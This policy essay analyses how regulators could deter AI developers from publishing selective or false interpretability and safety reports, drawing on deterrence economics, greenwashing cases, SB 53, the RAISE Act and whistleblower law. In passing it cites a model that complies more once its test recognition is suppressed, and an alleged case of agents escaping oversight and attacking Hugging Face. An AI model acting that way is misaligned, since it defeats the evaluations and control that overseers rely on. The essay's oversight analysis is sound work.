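Interpretability methods change quickly, so a regulator who fixes a reporting template now may choose the wrong one. If a 2024 law had required every developer to publish an interpretability score for its autoencoders, developers would still be publishing it, even though Korznikov and colleagues have since matched that score almost exactly with partly random autoencoders. The template would also have left out written readouts of activations, which came later. Berg and colleagues opposed a single method for ESG ratings for similar reasons.

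The specimen avoids most of this problem because its fields don't depend on the method. A researcher who uses a probe, a circuit or a technique not yet invented can still state a plan, list her runs, choose a baseline and say what would prove her wrong. Clinical registries similarly let researchers choose their own outcomes, then hold them to those choices. Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, since researchers often have good reasons to change their plans. They added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun and told readers about both.

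Registration would become a burden if it covered all research. Many discoveries about models begin when a researcher notices something odd in the activations, and researchers can't register what they don't expect to find. The requirement should therefore apply only to findings that a developer uses as evidence of safety. The developer's researchers could explore freely, then register the claim they want to make and test it on new transcripts.

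Box-ticking is harder to prevent. American food labels have had fixed fields for decades, and Shen and colleagues write that 48% of the products the FDA sampled in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies later stopped checking random samples. After a new rule required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, since a company risks less by declaring an allergen than by missing one. An AI developer could respond to registration just as defensively, by filing 200 trivial plans to hide the one that matters, or by setting its standard for success so low that every result would meet it.

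A form can't by itself stop a developer from setting a standard that is too easy to meet. Someone who understands the methods has to read the plan before the developer carries it out and send it back if the standard is too easy, as journals do with registered reports. Few regulators employ many such people, so they should ask for full entries only on the handful of internal findings that a developer's safety argument depends on.

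## Making false and misleading reports costly

An auditor can prove that a published result is false, and a registry can show that a result is missing. But a developer has little reason to report more honestly unless it loses more by getting caught than it gained by misleading. Environmental and securities regulators have tried for decades to impose such losses, and some companies have responded by disclosing less.

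### When a false statement pays

Gary Becker set out the economics of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If p is the chance of being caught and punished, F the fine and G the gain from lying, a company that cares only about money is deterred when

p·F > G

California and New York cap the fine for a large AI developer's first false safety statement at $1 million. If the chance of punishment is 10%, the expected fine is $100,000. The fine applies only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so the expected fine is less than two hours' revenue. Even if regulators caught every lie, a $1 million fine would deter only lies worth less than $1 million to the developer.

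A 10% chance that a false report is detected and proven is plausible. Suppose there is a 40% chance that somebody with access repeats the analysis, a 50% chance that they then find the falsehood, and a 50% chance that the state can then prove its case. The chance of all three is 10%. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of frauds at large American public companies come to light, even though those companies have audited accounts and investors who profit from exposing fraud.

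In Becker's formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. But a company caught lying also loses customers, investors and staff. If those losses are L, the condition becomes

p·(F + L) > G

A higher fine raises only F, while better detection makes the company more likely to suffer both losses. Suppose a false statement earns a developer $5 million and exposure would cost it $20 million in lost business:

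| Policy | Chance of being caught | Fine | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current cap | 10% | $1 million | $2.1 million |
| Triple the fine | 10% | $3 million | $2.3 million |
| Rerun every important result | 25% | $1 million | $5.25 million |
| Raise only the fine until lying no longer pays | 10% | $30 million | $5 million |

The third row assumes that the regulator has somebody reproduce every number the safety argument depends on, which raises the 40% to 100%. Early detection also reduces G, because the developer has less time to profit from the lie. If customers don't care about the falsehood, though, L is close to zero and this advantage disappears. Fines matter most for claims that only specialists can understand, including many interpretability claims.

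### What followed action against greenwashing

The case of DWS, a German fund manager, shows how large L can be. In August 2021 its former head of sustainability, Desiree Fixler, publicly accused it of overstating how much it used environmental and social criteria to choose investments. Its shares fell by more than a tenth in a day, cutting its market value by roughly €1 billion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined its American subsidiary $19 million over such claims in 2023, and German prosecutors fined DWS €25 million in 2025.

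DWS described €459 billion of its assets as "ESG integrated" in its report for 2020. A year later, it reported €115 billion in ESG assets under a narrower definition. This looks like a correction, since DWS kept reporting a figure and made it more defensible. But this is one company's response, and it came before either fine, so it is better evidence that exposure changes what companies report than that punishment does.

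Since 31 May 2024, an anti-greenwashing rule has required UK financial firms to make sustainability claims that are fair, clear and not misleading. Under the regulator's guidance, firms should also not leave out important information. The Advertising Standards Authority had applied the same idea in 2022, when it ruled against two HSBC posters about financing the transition to net zero and planting trees because they omitted the emissions that HSBC also financed. A selective interpretability report misleads in the same way. Nobody appears to have measured whether the 2024 rule has made claims more accurate.

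The European Union tried to stop false environmental claims before publication. A 2020 study for the European Commission judged 53% of 150 sampled environmental claims vague, misleading or unfounded. The Green Claims Directive, proposed in 2023, would have required companies to get environmental claims independently verified before making them. In June 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, Italy dropped its support, and the final negotiations were cancelled. The proposal then stalled, so its effect can't be measured. A separate directive, which member states were due to apply from 27 September 2026, bans generic claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can show recognised excellent environmental performance.

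Canada provides the clearest example of companies going silent. A law of June 2024 required companies to base environmental claims about their business on "adequate and proper substantiation" under an internationally recognised methodology. The maximum penalty was C$10 million or three times the benefit from the claim, whichever was greater, or 3% of worldwide revenue if the benefit couldn't be calculated. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, promptly removed the content from its website. In its November 2025 budget, the government said the provisions had created uncertainty and slowed some companies' environmental efforts. It proposed dropping the methodology requirement and the right of private groups to bring greenwashing cases, and the law was later amended.

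Royal Bank of Canada reacted in 2025 by dropping a doubtful number, its target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance, after concluding that its method may not have measured some of the activity properly. It also cited the new law when it declined to publish how its financing of low-carbon energy compared with its financing of fossil fuels, a comparison that may have been useful to readers.

A regulator therefore shouldn't judge such a law by counting deleted claims. If companies make 100 claims, 40 of them false, and delete half at random, the number of false claims falls to 20. But 40% of the remaining claims are still false, so readers have no more reason to trust them, and 30 true claims are gone. Showing that the law worked requires comparing the share of false claims before and after it, but the only evidence from Canada is cases and complaints.

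Researchers have studied whether liability under securities law makes companies disclose less. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) examined 827 class actions over what companies had told investors, and found that companies provided less information after being sued. But in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, Joel Houston, Chen Lin and colleagues (2019) found that when court rulings raised the risk of lawsuits in some parts of the United States, companies there issued more earnings forecasts, especially of bad news.

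The two results are compatible. Investors often sue when bad news arrives late, so an early warning can protect a company that hasn't yet been sued. Liability encourages disclosure if staying silent is also risky. But an AI developer risks little by omitting an analysis that nobody else knows it ran. This resembles Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which fear of punishment can lead a company to disclose nothing.

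### Exaggerated claims about AI

American authorities have already used general fraud and consumer law against companies that exaggerated their AI. *Criminally Overhyped* (Hodge, 2026) describes several cases. In March 2024 the SEC charged two investment firms with misleading clients about their use of AI. In 2025 prosecutors charged the former head of Nate, a shopping app, who had told investors that the app worked without human intervention. According to the charges, its automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of workers in the Philippines processed the purchases.

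The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued several companies in September 2024, including one that sold an "AI lawyer". But enforcement can reverse with a change of government. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate customer reviews.

These actions show that existing law covers false claims about AI, but nobody has shown that they made other companies more truthful. The falsehoods involved were also much easier to prove than a mislabelled feature. Investigators could count the workers in Nate's call centre, but they would need evidence from inside the developer to prove a lie about a model's internals.

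Mandatory reports can supply some of that evidence. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) discusses a lawsuit by General Motors investors over Cruise, GM's driverless-car company. After a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet, the company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to give regulators the full account. In 2025 a judge used that record to let important parts of the suit proceed, including the question of whether the company had known its statements were misleading.

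The judge also held that investors could sue over the claim of "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition, but not over "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, conclude that public statements are safer in plain, nontechnical language that is harder to test against a definition. This is sensible legal advice but bad for readers, because it encourages developers to write "we looked carefully inside our model", which carries almost no legal risk, instead of something a court could check, such as "43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher".

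### The law on AI developers' safety statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars developers of the most computationally demanding models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead readers about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement isn't protected.

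Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only large developers can be fined. Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, their changes included adding the good-faith exemption and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has almost the same ban and exception as California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Customers can't sue under the act. Illinois has also enacted a law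 on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's.

Connecticut took a narrower approach. The section on frontier developers in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as SB 5, protects employees who report catastrophic risks but does not ban false safety statements. It has applied since 1 October 2026, and the maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation.

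The EU's AI Act has far larger fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in answer to a formal request. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, so a 10% chance of paying it is an expected cost of €30 million. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* describes a lower limit for misleading national authorities and certification bodies, which for most companies is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

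### Whether a selective but true report breaks these laws

Suppose that the invented developer with 400 safety tests prints its 2% compliance rate and omits the 9% it found after suppressing test recognition.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does omitting the 9% break it? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Possibly, if the statement concerns catastrophic risk and the omission makes it misleading |
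| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Possibly, on the same conditions |
| Connecticut SB 5, section on frontier developers | In force | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | In force | Probably not by publication alone, but yes if the Commission formally requests all the results and the developer leaves out the 9% |

In California, the legal risk of leaving out a result depends largely on what the developer says around it. American securities law distinguishes a pure omission, where a company doesn't mention a subject, from a half-truth, where what it says is misleading without the missing fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission doesn't violate an important SEC rule's ban on misleading statements, but a half-truth can. If a California court used the same distinction, a developer whose system card never mentioned compliance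 rates would probably be safe. The developer would be at much greater risk if the card cited the 2% as evidence that the model wouldn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

Whether the ban applies also depends on what the tests covered. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. If the harmful requests were for insults or minor scams, even a plain lie about the results might fall outside the ban. Lies about many interpretability findings on flattery, bias or invented facts might also fall outside it.

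The developer could also defend itself by saying that it distrusted the 9% because the model's answers were garbled. This defence is reasonable if the developer's records show that researchers raised the concern at the time and checked some answers, but much weaker if the concern first appears after the attorney general gets in touch.

New York's original act barred knowingly false or materially misleading "statements or omissions", according to the National Law Review. The amended ban covers only statements, but it no longer requires proof that the developer acted knowingly, so a careless half-truth may now be easier to punish.

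Both states also require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. If the suppressed run was part of such an assessment, omitting it might make the summary inadequate, even if every sentence in it was true. But the developer writes the framework that sets which assessments it must carry out, and a summary can leave out a lot. If the developer redacts the document, it must keep an unredacted copy for five years, but that rule doesn't cover an analysis that was never in the document.

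New York could close this gap without a new law. The act lets its AI oversight office consider additional reporting requirements, which could include a list of the analyses behind each safety claim. A separate bill introduced in May, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would address third-party verification.

California's attorney general has relied on older law. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it tested agents under strict control and constant oversight, but it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.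 The state still has to prove these allegations.

The front page of the complaint cites public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans misleading business practices whether or not they involve catastrophic risk. The law's penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count many violations in one campaign, so the total can exceed SB 53's $1 million.

In this case, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim. California's attorney general then served the company with an investigative subpoena, announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Investigators can use a subpoena to obtain logs and internal messages that readers of a system card will not see. But a misleading interpretability report has no obvious victim who would complain.

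### Free-speech challenges

In the United States, a company required to publish something can argue that the requirement violates its freedom of speech. Bans on false commercial statements are easier to defend, because the Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising. Since *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court has generally let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

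Courts have been less willing to uphold rules that make companies express a judgment. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down a requirement that companies say their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around Congo. In 2024 a different appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and other contested categories.

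xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training data, has so far gone the state's way. As Pao and colleagues report, a federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued, reasoning that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality. xAI was still appealing in June. Federal policy may bring more challenges, since a presidential order of December 2025 told officials to identify state AI laws that might compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment.

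A rule requiring developers to state how many transcripts they examined is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than one requiring them to state whether their model is deceptive. Researchers can count transcripts, but they disagree about what qualifies as deception inside a model, so a court could see the second rule as compelling developers to express an opinion.

### Employees who know what was left out

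An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a result is missing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees uncovered about 17% of the cases, journalists and industry regulators about 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Fixler's role at DWS fits this pattern.

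Among whistleblowing employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In healthcare, where a federal law gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers from fraud, employees exposed 41% of fraud cases, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

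SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Lawmakers also removed contractors from coverage.

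A researcher who trained the probe behind a misleading figure might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53, but it is least useful where it is unclear what SB 53 bans. If omitting the 9% was legal, the researcher has no violation to report. She would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger, which is hard to do if she knows only that a table is missing a row.

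New York's final act has no whistleblower section, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes, so employees there depend on general labour law. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

A reward paid as a share of the fine would do little to encourage reporting under current American caps on fines. Even 30% of a $1 million fine is $300,000, which may be less than a researcher at a leading developer would lose by giving up her job and shares. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it released former staff from the terms. A regulator could instead offer fixed rewards and protect anyone who reports that a registered or required result is missing, even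 if she doesn't believe a catastrophe is likely. An auditor can check such a tip in a day if the employee names the analysis.

### A duty to report and a safe harbour

Heavy penalties for voluntary statements can silence honest developers too. Suppose a developer's result has a chance e of being wrong through honest error, and a chance p of being punished if it is. A developer that may choose not to publish will do so only if the benefit exceeds

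e·p·F

With e = 5%, p = 50% and a fine of $1 million, the expected fine is $25,000, which is unlikely to stop anybody from publishing. If the same error could bring a €300 million fine, the expected fine would be €7.5 million, and few companies would publish a voluntary four-page analysis at that price. If fines are large enough to deter lying, regulators therefore also need to penalize companies for staying silent and keep the penalties for honest errors low.

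Under a duty to report, developers can be penalised for staying silent. In the comments on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant argues that the penalty for false statements is worth having as long as developers must make sufficiently detailed statements about catastrophic risk. Developers already have reasons to avoid the subject, according to another comment. SB 53 requires developers to summarise results, which is a start, but they can still drop interpretability from their frameworks. The duty should cover every internal finding that a safety argument relies on, and every planned analysis that could have contradicted it.

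A safe harbour limits the penalties for honest errors, and American securities law shows that it can also encourage disclosure. In 1995 Congress shielded companies' forecasts from private lawsuits under certain conditions. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) found that technology and pharmaceutical companies issued more forecasts afterwards, with no evident loss of accuracy. Companies at greater risk of lawsuits increased their forecasts more, which makes the law a more likely cause than a general trend.

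A company can qualify for that safe harbour by adding "meaningful cautionary statements" to its forecast, and some courts have held that this protects the company even if it knew the forecast was false. An AI developer could exploit a similar rule by printing "interpretability methods are immature" at the top of every report. The warning would be true, but readers still wouldn't know that the developer had left out the 9%.

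The safe harbour should depend on conduct that an auditor can verify. A developer would qualify if it registered the analysis, listed every run, kept the code and records, and corrected any error within, say, 30 days of learning about it. The safe harbour would cover measurement errors and reasonable disputes over interpretation. It would not cover leaving a logged result off the list, unless the developer could show that this was a clerical mistake. The state would no longer have to prove that an omission was deliberate, because the developer would have to explain it.

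The hypothetical developer that divided 12 recognitions by 400 instead of 40 would be protected if it corrected its 3% figure promptly. A developer would not be protected if its researchers knew that the true figure was 30%, or if it hid the suppressed run. A team that listed that run and explained that it distrusted the garbled answers would stay protected even if an auditor later found the answers usable.

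The US Environmental Protection Agency has used a similar bargain since the 1990s. If a company finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and meets other conditions, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine but can still recover whatever the company earned from the violation. AI regulators should keep that power, because otherwise a developer could profit from an honest mistake by being slow to check its own work.
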